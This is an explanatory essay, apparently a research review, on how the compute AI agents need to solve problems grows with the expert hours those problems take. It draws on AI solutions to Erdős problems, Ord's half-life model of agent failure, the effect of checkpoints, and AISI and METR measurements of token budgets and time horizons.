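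Rating a problem in advance at least prevents people from adjusting its importance based on who or what solved it. Will Brian placed a conjecture that he and Paul Larson had been unable to prove since 2019 in the lowest tier, and predicted that a solution would probably lead to new questions. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that after an AI system solved it, he planned to publish the solution and perhaps some follow-on work prompted by its ideas.

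### How much work has an old problem received?

On 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, another OpenAI model, produced a proof for Erdős problem #728. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", although similar results with similar proofs already existed.

The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* describes the caveats Tao attached to his public list of AI solutions to Erdős problems. He says the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that mathematicians never seriously tried many of the easier ones. Some problems listed as open turned out to have published solutions already. People also rarely report failures, so a success rate can't be calculated from the announced successes. Tao estimated that the AI tools of the time could solve only 1–2% of the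 open Erdős problems with minimal human help.

According to Scientific American, AI tools had helped to mark about 100 Erdős problems as solved since October 2025, mostly by finding old solutions in the literature.

A rough calculation shows how little we can learn from a problem's age. It compares two problems that have both been open for 50 years. The numbers of mathematicians below are within the range that Epoch AI's contributors gave for their own problems. The hours per person are assumptions. Twenty-five hours is about three working days, and 1,000 hours is half a working year.

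| | Little-known problem | Famous problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians who seriously tried it | 2 | 50 |
| Hours each | 25 | 1,000 |
| Total expert hours | 50 | 50,000 |
| Average hours per year open | 1 | 1,000 |

Comparing human effort with compute by a problem's age would treat these two problems as equal, although one had received a thousand times as much work. Even correct totals would cover only the hours people had spent without success. A problem with 50 failed hours might need another 10 or another 100,000. Its research-hour equivalent is unknown until it is solved, and perhaps even then if a machine solves it.

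Unreported failures similarly make AI solutions look cheaper than they are. A company that announces five solutions may have tried ten problems or a thousand. If it spent the same compute on each problem, its true cost per solution would be a hundred times higher with a thousand problems than with ten. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this by fixing their 68 problems in advance and reporting every result. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none.

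Tao's warning about neglected problems does not apply to everything AI has solved since January. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, had criticised the site's use as a benchmark. He and Adamczewski still single out three AI solutions, including the one to the unit distance problem, because those problems were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers.

### Lunt's argument that language models think shallowly

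When GPT-4.5 was a recent model, Taylor Lunt argued that language models are basically incapable of the kind of thinking that produces new ideas. In Lunt's view, most valuable problems require searching a space of possibilities that grows exponentially. Chess, for example, has at least 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. Ruling out obvious blunders reduces this to about 10<sup>40</sup>, and further patterns and rules of thumb narrow the search again. Lunt uses "deep thinking" for the laborious search that discovers such insights and "shallow thinking" for applying existing ones, which takes little effort.

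The main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. Its deep thinking took place during training. Playing a game afterwards took 10 to 100 billion times less compute, by Lunt's estimate, because it could use what it had already learned. Lunt thinks that a language model answering a question is like the finished Go program, except that its insights come mostly from human writing. To find new insights, it would need an amount of compute closer to that of training for each new problem. Lunt guessed, very roughly, that GPT-4.5 fell short by a factor of at least a million. If the available compute grew 2.25-fold a year, closing a million-fold gap would take about 17 years.

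Lunt does not claim that this is impossible in principle. A model that kept notes on its own practice games could eventually learn chess from nothing, but it would need an absurd amount of compute. The dispute is therefore largely about how steeply the required compute rises.

A good reply is that AlphaGo Zero itself found its insights by trying moves and learning which ones won. A proof checker can provide similar feedback, both during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and when a trained model proposes an argument, tests it and revises it. The trained model can therefore search for new ideas even though its parameters stay fixed. The appeal to exponential growth is also weaker than it looks, because it describes how the computation needed for a whole family of problems rises with their size, while a conjecture is a single problem and may have a short proof, as the Erdős–Sós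 conjecture did.

New mathematics may also come from combining old ideas. Understanding AI quotes Tao as saying in March 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A model trained on work in both areas might find such a connection without the kind of search Lunt describes. After the proof appeared in November, it was unclear whether it contained new concepts. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that the proof's approach was quite different from that of an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, which had used many familiar ideas.

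The problems AI systems have solved are difficult for Lunt's argument because either they required deep thinking and AI systems can do it, at least with human partners, or shallow thinking can solve much more than Lunt expected. Lunt acknowledges that it is hard to tell which kind of thinking a solution required, and proposes a test with randomly generated games, where knowledge of existing games gives no advantage. In a simpler version with new board games, Lunt found that models differed less on complex games than on simple ones, as one would expect if better models had improved mainly at shallow thinking. But the models generally did poorly on the complex games, which would also narrow the differences between them.

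### Bessis's argument that mathematics produces understanding

Bessis accepts that AI will prove difficult theorems but doubts that this captures what matters in mathematics. He follows the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Proving a major theorem was so hard for people that they usually had to develop new concepts to do it, which made a proof good evidence of a conceptual advance. Bessis argues that this no longer holds with AI, because a system may prove the theorem without producing a concept that anyone can use.

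One of Bessis's examples is a formal version of Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on sphere packing. The company Math Inc generated it with AI, and it ran to about 200,000 lines of Lean. The Mathlib community reacted angrily, partly because the code had no clear definitions or reusable parts for others to build on. Bessis also imagined a laboratory spending billions of dollars on an unreadable two-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He did not expect exactly that to happen, but the proof that appeared in November was more than eight times as long as the one he imagined.

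De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. By their definition, the AI proofs have not given people that insight.

Bessis is right that the number of problems solved is a poor measure of progress if the aim is human understanding. Adamczewski and Bloom agree that the effect of AI solutions on mathematics will depend on experts understanding them. But Bessis's argument is about the value of solutions. It gives no reason to think that compute will stop producing them, and he expects AI to become much better at proving theorems.

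Understanding can also come after the proof. When Bloom studied GPT-6 Astra's disproof of the first Erdős problem, which dates from 1931, he restated the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. It is much less certain that people can do the same with 17 million lines of Lean. Bessis expects machines to learn to simplify and reorganise proofs eventually, but he considered their ability to do so in early 2026 barely above zero.

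## How could compute cost grow with the expert hours a problem takes?

Let *h* be the number of expert hours a problem takes, and let *C*(*h*) be the compute an AI system needs to solve it at a fixed success rate, such as 50%. The labor cost of human experts is roughly proportional to *h*. *C*(*h*) could also rise in proportion to *h*, or it could rise much faster or without limit. Which of these is true matters little for a problem that takes an afternoon but a great deal for one that takes 10,000 hours, about five years of one person's work.

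### Four cost curves

The compute needed grows in proportion to expert hours *h* when a problem splits into parts that a verifier can check one at a time. A failed attempt at one part then wastes only the compute spent on that attempt. Translating a finished proof into Lean comes close to this, because the checker accepts or rejects each intermediate result separately.

Compute grows as a power law in expert hours, with an exponent above 1, when the parts of a problem also have to fit together. Ten parts form 45 pairs and a hundred parts form 4,950, so if most of the compute goes into reconciling pairs, a problem that takes ten times as many expert hours needs about a hundred times as much compute.

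The compute needed grows exponentially with the expert hours a problem takes when a single early error ruins the whole attempt and nobody notices until the end. Each additional hour of work then multiplies the number of attempts needed by the same factor.

Finally, there may be a ceiling on what inference compute can achieve. If a model never proposes the idea that a solution needs, more inference compute won't help until further training supplies that idea. In the comments on *COT Scaling Implies Slower Takeoff Speeds*, a LessWrong post written when OpenAI's o1 was new, one reader wrote that "no amount of inference compute can make GPT-2 solve AIME". Another replied that nobody had trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to reason at length, and that a model of its size might get much further with such training. Both could be right, because the ceiling depends on how a model was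 trained as well as on its size.

| Cost curve | Formula | Effect of doubling the hours |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | *ch* | Cost doubles |
| Power law | *ch*<sup>α</sup>, with α > 1 | Cost rises by a factor of 2<sup>α</sup> |
| Exponential | *ch* · 2<sup>*h*/*H*</sup> | Cost per attempt doubles, number of attempts is squared |
| Ceiling | No finite cost above some *h* | The problem may become unsolvable |

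Here *c* is the compute cost per hour-equivalent of work, and *H* is the number of hours over which the chance of success halves.

Different problems may follow different curves. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, said that the returns to human intelligence range from less than proportional to exponential depending on the task, and that some tasks are "basically impossible" below a certain level. Among problems that take experts the same number of hours, some may also be unsolvable with any amount of compute. If a model lacks a necessary idea for 30% of them, a finite amount of compute can solve half of the set, but no amount can solve 80%.

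### Ord's half-life model

The exponential curve follows from a simple model of how AI agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If it is constant, the probability of success is

*p*(*h*) = 2<sup>−*h*/*H*</sup>

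where *H* is the agent's half-life, which is the same as METR's 50% time horizon. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many independent subtasks, all of which have to succeed. An hour of work carries the same risk whether it is treated as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces. The model also implies that agents are poor at recovering from their own mistakes.

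The evidence came from METR's 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. Ord drew exponential curves over the published results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, which have one more parameter. He did no formal statistical comparison and called the result suggestive. Under a constant hazard, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that models' 80% lengths were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% lengths. These ratios are all below a third, which suggests that the hazard, at least as averaged over tasks, is not quite constant.

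The model gives a cost curve once we add retries. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of attempts needed is 1/*p*, or 2<sup>*h*/*H*</sup>. If every attempt runs to the end, the average cost is

*C*(*h*) = *ch* · 2<sup>*h*/*H*</sup>

For long problems, reaching a 50% chance of at least one success takes about 0.7 times this amount, and reaching a 90% chance takes about 2.3 times. These factors don't affect the shape of the curve.

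The formula assumes that an hour-equivalent costs the same in a long task as in a short one. Ord made this assumption in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) when a reader asked what higher reliability would cost. Ord answered that if an agent can do a 70-minute task for $100 with a 50% success rate, it should be able to do a one-minute task with a 99% success rate for $1.43.

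### Whole-problem retries and checkpoints

Suppose, for illustration, that an hour-equivalent of work costs $1 and *H* is 100 hours. A 1,000-hour problem then spans ten half-lives, so on average one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. Each attempt costs $1,000, so solving the problem costs about $1 million on average.

Now suppose that a verifier can check each 100-hour segment before the next one begins. A segment succeeds half of the time, so it takes two tries on average and costs $200. Ten segments cost $2,000. More generally, if the checks come every *s* hours, the cost is

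*C*(*h*) = *ch* · 2<sup>*s*/*H*</sup>

The length of the whole problem is no longer in the exponent, and the cost grows in proportion to *h*.

In an intermediate case, a monitor detects every error as soon as it happens, but the agent still has to start again from the beginning. Under a constant hazard, the average cost is then *c*(2<sup>*h*/*H*</sup> − 1)*H*/ln 2. This is lower than for full attempts but still exponential in *h*, so avoiding exponential growth depends on not having to start over.

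| Method | 1,000-hour problem | 10,000-hour problem |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the whole problem | $1 million | about $10<sup>34</sup> |
| Stop at the first error, then start again | $148,000 | about $10<sup>32</sup> |
| Check every 100 hours and keep what passes | $2,000 | $20,000 |

Early detection alone cuts the cost of the 1,000-hour problem by a factor of about seven, and keeping the correct work cuts it by a further factor of more than 70. At 10,000 hours, the checked version costs about as much as a used car, while retrying the whole problem would cost about 10^20 times the world economy's yearly output.

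In this model, the price of compute matters less than whether someone can check the intermediate steps. With a budget of $1 million and no checks, a thousandfold fall in the price of compute would extend the agent's reach from 1,000 hours to about 1,900. Doubling the half-life would extend it nearly as far. *Agent Economics*, a back-of-the-envelope calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues on similar grounds that price cuts alone cannot meaningfully shift the point at which agents become more expensive than people, and that the half-life is the only parameter that matters much. This is right for unchecked work. If a human expert costs $100 an hour, the agent in the example is cheaper for problems of up to about 660 hours, and a tenfold price cut raises that limit only to about 1,000. With a check every 100 hours, however, the agent is cheaper for problems of any length.

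Checks are free in this example, which is nearly true when a program runs a test suite but not when an expert reads the work. If each check took an expert 100 hours at $100 an hour, the 20 checks on the 1,000-hour problem would cost $200,000, a hundred times as much as the compute. Retrying the whole problem would cost even more, because the expert would have to read about a thousand complete attempts.

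### If the hazard is not constant

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, crediting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which replaces *h*/*H* in the exponent with (*h*/*H*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The hazard is constant when *k* is 1. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first few hours is less likely to fail in the next few. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

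METR uses a different curve, the log-logistic, *p* = 1/(1 + (*h*/*H*)<sup>β</sup>). When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average number of attempts is then 1 + *h*/*H*, and the cost approaches a power law with an exponent of 2 as *h* grows. Falling hazards can therefore produce the second cost curve even if the parts don't need to be reconciled.

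With the same $1 an hour and 50% success at 100 hours, whole-problem retries would cost:

| Hazard during the attempt | 1,000-hour problem | 10,000-hour problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rising (Weibull, *k* = 1.5) | $3 trillion | about $10<sup>305</sup> |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | $1 million | about $10<sup>34</sup> |
| Falling (*k* = 0.6) | $16,000 | $590 million |
| Falling (*k* = 0.37) | $5,100 | $450,000 |
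| Falling (log-logistic, β = 1) | $11,000 | $1 million |

Ord reports that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit the data about equally well, with the log-logistic fitting slightly better. But with *k* at 0.6, their estimates of the compute needed for a 10,000-hour problem differ almost 600-fold. METR's tasks are far too short to show which curve is more accurate at that length.

A more serious difficulty, which Ord mentioned in a 2025 footnote, is that tasks of the same length may carry different risks of failure per hour. As in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of repeated attempts, averaging over easy and hard cases makes the success rate fall more slowly with task length, even if the hazard within each task is constant. Ruiqi Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that every log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less could arise this way. A time-horizon curve therefore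 cannot show that the hazard falls within a task.

The two explanations imply very different amounts of compute. In the last row of the table, one in eleven attempts at a 1,000-hour problem succeeds on average. If every such problem has the same chance of success, a problem takes eleven attempts on average. If each problem instead has its own constant hazard, varying in the way that produces this curve, the median problem takes 1,024 attempts, as in Ord's original model. In that case, the easier problems account for most of the successes, so a forecaster who applied the average success rate to one particular problem would usually underestimate how many attempts it needs.

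Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the explanations. Suppose half of all runs on tasks of a certain length succeed. If every task has a 50% chance, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed half the time. The more the runs agree, the more of the gradual decline in the average comes from differences between tasks, and the less of it a falling hazard within tasks can explain.

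Zhao applied this test to METR's data, and it did not clearly indicate a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the earlier of two data releases, it pointed to a rising hazard. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These findings rest on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, including that a ten-hour task resembles a one-hour task continued for ten hours. They cast doubt on the low figures in the table but do not establish the high ones.

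In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine older, mostly small models on artificial tasks, such as following a hidden chain of links, and varied the number of steps directly. The success rate fell by a constant factor with each added step in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the chain-following task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight steps but 13% with sixteen, where a constant hazard would predict 76%. Accuracy per step also fell, from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. Mittal takes this as evidence of a rising hazard, but models rarely recovered from an error, so one early mistake would make the later steps wrong even if the risk of a new mistake stayed the same.

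### If tries are not independent, or nobody knows the segments

The agreement between runs also undermines the assumption that tries are independent. Zhao reports that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A commenter on *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* thought that AI systems might avoid repeating mistakes more easily than people do, since they can start with a cleared memory and a different prompt. The high agreement suggests that fresh starts alone do not prevent repeated mistakes.

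In the worst case, checkpoints don't help. Suppose an agent always solves half of all 100-hour segments and never solves the rest. Its success rate at 100 hours is still 50%, but retrying a failed segment never works. The chance that it can solve all ten segments of a 1,000-hour problem is one in 1,024, and more compute won't raise it. Almost all problems of that length are then unsolvable at any cost, rather than exponentially more expensive. The $2,000 figure in the example assumes that the agent can solve every segment and fails only by chance.

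The remaining assumption is that someone knows how to divide the problem into segments. This is often realistic for a software project, but an open problem may have no known plan. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it helps solve the problem, so an agent could pass nine checks in a row on a plan that ultimately fails. If only one plan in fifty leads to a solution, and each takes ten checked segments to test, the average cost rises from $2,000 to $100,000. That is still a tenth of the cost of retrying the whole problem with a known plan. If no plan the agent can think of works, the cost has no limit.

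Later segments also depend on the information the agent keeps from earlier ones. Success fell faster with the number of steps when Mittal gave models a shortened record of their previous work instead of the full history. A checkpoint that passes on too little information could therefore lower the next segment's success rate.

### Would long reasoning slow down AI progress?

*COT Scaling Implies Slower Takeoff Speeds* argues that AI takeoff will be slower because long chains of thought (COT), the intermediate steps a model writes out, take a lot of compute. Takeoff is the transition from AI below human ability to AI far above it. A fast takeoff takes hours or days, and a slow one takes months or years. The post argues that inference compute can substitute for training compute, and that each equal gain requires multiplying the compute. Giving the current model 100 times the inference compute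 would therefore show what a model trained on 100 times the compute will be able to do. New abilities would then appear first in slow, compute-heavy runs of existing models, not suddenly at the end of a training run.

One commenter answered that if someone can solve a problem in a month, a less capable person who has failed for 20 years is unlikely to succeed in 40. If the same holds for models, longer reasoning would stop helping before it became long enough to slow anything down, because models think quickly. The commenter assumed that a model produces 100 tokens a second around the clock and a person produces one token a second for eight hours a day, which makes the model 300 times faster. At that rate, the model would get through 20 years of human reasoning in 24 days, and a one-year delay would require a single line of thought as long as 300 years of human work.

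A defender of the post objected that if returns are logarithmic, the fair comparison is between one month, 100 months and 10,000 months, not between 20 years and 40. The first commenter replied that people solve hard problems by reducing them to simpler ones, not by thinking for that long, and that science advances at a linear speed within the range of difficulty humans can manage. This is an argument for compute cost growing proportionally with expert hours up to a ceiling. It leaves out the work of finding the reduction, which can be the hard part, as it was for Bessis when he looked for the right definitions.

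The defender then argued that human experience covers too narrow a range to be informative, because two hours of thought and a whole career spent on one problem differ by less than three orders of magnitude. The difference is actually 4.6 orders of magnitude, since a career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, or 40,000 times as long as two hours. Human experience is therefore more relevant to long reasoning than the defender allowed. It is still hard to interpret, because hardly anyone spends every working hour on one problem, and those who come close have usually chosen problems that had already defeated shorter efforts.

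Another objection from the same discussion seems stronger, namely that the gradual progress predicted in the post could end abruptly. If every further gain requires multiplying the compute, a new method 100 times as efficient would immediately provide gains that otherwise require 100 times the spending. Long and expensive reasoning could help researchers find such a method.

### Limits on running work in parallel

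Whole-problem retries are easy to run in parallel. In the worked example, 1,024 agents could make 1,024 attempts in the time of one, but the total cost would still be $1 million. Doing the same for the 10,000-hour problem would take about 10<sup>30</sup> agents.

Checked segments have to be done partly in sequence, because each one builds on the last. Ten agents could try the same segment at once, with a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeds. They would finish the 1,000-hour problem in ten rounds about 99% of the time, at a cost of $10,000. One agent would need about 20 rounds and $2,000 on average, so halving the time takes five times as much compute.

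Dividing a problem among agents can make it cheaper if the problem splits into parts that can be checked. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that dividing is strictly worse than having one agent retry, because if the hazard falls during a task, every new agent starts again at the high initial hazard. This is correct when there are no checks. With *k* at 0.6, a single agent would complete the 1,000-hour problem once in 16 tries, while a chain of ten fresh agents would succeed once in 1,024. But with a check after each segment, the chain costs $2,000 and the single agent $16,000.

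Commenters on the slower-takeoff post also mention communication overhead and Amdahl's law, which limits the speed gained from parallel work. If a fraction *f* of the work must be serial, *n* agents can finish it at most

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*n*)

times as fast as one. With 1% serial work, 10,000 agents, about as many as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, would be 99 times as fast as a single agent. With 10% serial work they would be only ten times as fast. They also form about 50 million pairs, so if every agent had to read what every other agent wrote, reading would soon take up most of the compute.

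Checking can be the slowest serial step. If a model needs no more tokens than a person, then at 100 tokens a second it would finish 10,000 hours of a person's work in about 100 hours, or 200 hours with an average of two tries per segment. A proof checker might add little time. But if each of the 200 submitted segments had to wait a week for an expert to read it, the project would take almost four years.

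## What do tests on tasks with known human times show?

To find out which compute curve fits, researchers need to know how long a task takes a skilled person and how much compute a model needs to do it. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, gave models far more tokens than benchmarks usually allow and plotted token use against human working time.

### How much do larger budgets help?

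The AISI paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six of them, three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT, made ten attempts at every task in five benchmarks. In half of the attempts, the model learned whether each submitted answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that the answer had been received. The paper also includes earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. One is a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden string. The other is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack.

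The study combined three ways of using more inference compute: larger token budgets, up to 999 answer submissions per attempt, and summaries that replaced earlier work when it grew too long for the context window.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain over the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
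| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Capture the flag | Cybersecurity | 71 | – | 50 million | All ten models still improving at the limit |
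| The Last Ones | Cybersecurity | 1 | – | 100 million | Three of five models still improving at the limit |

Raising the budget to more than 600 times the usual one barely improved performance on HealthBench. Performance on the two software benchmarks also improved little, but their usual budgets were already large. It rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post on the same research. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

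FrontierMath is the closest of the seven to research mathematics. Its gain averaged 11.7 points but varied widely between models, and it rests on only 12 problems. When models learned whether their answers were right, 65% of attempts succeeded, 30% ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, and only 5% ran out of tokens. Dividing the full budget among ten fresh attempts raised the average success rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and lowered it for three of the newer models. Most failures therefore came from a lack of different ideas, so a larger budget alone would probably not have prevented them.

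A model's average success rate on a benchmark tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) traces this pattern to individual tasks. A model uses a fairly similar number of tokens each time it solves a given task, so its success rate on that task rises in an S-shaped curve and then levels off. The average keeps rising because different tasks need different numbers of tokens. The smooth trend therefore partly reflects the benchmark's mix of tasks, and it does not guarantee that a larger budget will solve any particular unsolved task.

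### Tokens against human hours

AISI plotted the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each task against the time the task takes a skilled person. The tasks, which take people from under a minute to many hours, were 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own capture-the-flag challenges. The relation was a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling the human time multiplied the tokens by about 1.6 to 2. Of the possible curves for token use, this is closest to the proportional one.

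However, the fewest tokens in a successful run can understate how many tokens it takes to solve a task at a fixed success rate. Suppose each attempt uses 10 million tokens and one in a hundred succeeds. AISI's chart would show about 10 million tokens for this task, but solving it would take a billion on average. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure capability, describes cost-of-pass, which accounts for this by dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. AISI's chart also omits tasks that no model solved.

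AISI's fit is therefore evidence about *ch*, the cost of a single attempt in the exponential formula *ch* · 2<sup>*h*/*H*</sup>. It supports Ord's assumption that an hour-equivalent of work costs about the same in a long task as in a short one, but it cannot show how fast the number of attempts grows.

AISI also estimated models' 80% time horizons at two token budgets, which comes closer to measuring the compute needed for a fixed success rate. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon of one recent model grew from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and that of the leading models grew from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. A twentyfold increase in budget thus lengthened the horizon six or seven times. If the relation is a power law, the compute needed grows as human time to the power of 1.5 to 1.7, so a task twice as long takes about three times the compute.

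This resembles the second curve, the power law with an exponent above 1. The evidence is weak because each comparison has only two budgets, and an exponential curve can also pass through both points.

AISI's rule of thumb also suggests that token use rises more steeply with human time than its fit indicates. By this rule, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. If token use were proportional to human time, a 40-hour week would take 2,400 times as many tokens as a minute, which is millions or tens of millions. Taken literally, the rule implies an exponent of about 1.8. It may describe typical runs, while the fit describes those that use the fewest tokens. AISI has not yet published the underlying analysis.

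### RE-Bench and the case for larger budgets

METR had earlier seen larger budgets raise scores on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine learning research engineering. Joel Becker of METR writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that he and his colleagues expected the agents' scores to level off quickly as the number of attempts grew, because the models of the time, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, seemed too weak to benefit for long. The scores seemed to flatten slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but they kept rising when METR collected more data.

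This result is about repeated attempts, but Becker notes that a single attempt on RE-Bench typically reaches a plateau. A simple program can avoid the plateau by running several short attempts in turn and keeping the best, since the agent can usually see its score as it works. Few open problems in mathematics provide a running score.

Becker argues that many other benchmark scores are low because the models were allowed to do too little work. He would let a model work until its performance levels off, or until it has cost more than a person would. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine learning papers, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. On WeirdML, agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labour. Becker expects recent models to do much better on both with adequate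 budgets, but he did not test this. AISI's results support his argument on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam but not on HealthBench.

Rising scores do not show that progress is fast enough for hard problems. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures progress within a task by Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, and proves that keeping the best of many independent attempts raises the rating in proportion to the logarithm of compute. On four open-ended benchmarks, agents such as Claude Code and Codex improved no faster than this logarithmic rate after they had summarised their earlier work a few times. Expert contestants in a programming competition improved faster than the logarithmic rate as they spent more time.

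In July, METR (2026) found a similar difference, measured in dollars. It ran six agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,400 of labour, for each 1% improvement. It then looked for the budget at which an agent and a person would make the same progress, since the agent is the better investment below that budget and the person is above it.

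The crossing points lay between $0 and $3,000, or up to 20 hours of human work at METR's rate of $150 an hour. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs. METR thinks that its setup was wasteful, but that cheaper experiments would not change the crossing points dramatically because the agents' progress flattened.

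Running an agent twice does not double its gain, even if it beats a person at $1,000. METR suggests this is because an agent may be able to find only certain types of improvement. Once it has found those, further spending brings little, while a person can go on to other types. This would limit the gains from inference compute, but only for a particular model. METR also expects that agents will eventually outperform people at every budget.

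### METR's time horizon and its upper limit

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon that METR still uses. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides them into 157 software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, five RE-Bench problems, and 66 software actions that take under a minute.

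For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve to the model's chance of success as a function of human time, and finds the times at which that chance is 50% and 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the human times are probably too long for professionals who already know the project, because the people METR hires start without that context. Leaving out the people who failed probably biases the times downward.

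A task in this suite must be a single piece of work that can't be trivially divided. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. This rule excludes the work for which compute would most obviously grow in proportion to human time.

The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. METR's estimates changed in March after it corrected a mistake in its method, but a gap this wide means that the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer.

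Much of the gap probably comes from differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help with the mixed third, but probably much less with the tasks it always failed.

METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Estimating a 50% horizon requires enough tasks that the model usually fails, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Once a model solves most of these, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a task length beyond the range of the data, and a handful of tasks can change the result by many hours. AISI had the same difficulty with its cybersecurity tasks and reported that, without a cap of 2.5 million tokens,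 success rates were too high to calculate horizons. Its later estimate of 14 hours at 50 million tokens therefore deserves some caution.

The token budget also affects the measured rate of progress. The Decoder reports that AISI's cybersecurity horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget, but every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens. A forecast based on the slower trend would have long tasks becoming feasible much later.

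METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. Success rates in real research are also lower than the longest horizons suggest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help.

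### The price of a task

Ord and Redwood Research disagree about whether the hourly cost of AI agents rises as their tasks get longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that total spending also goes up when models do larger tasks, which would cost more for people to do as well.

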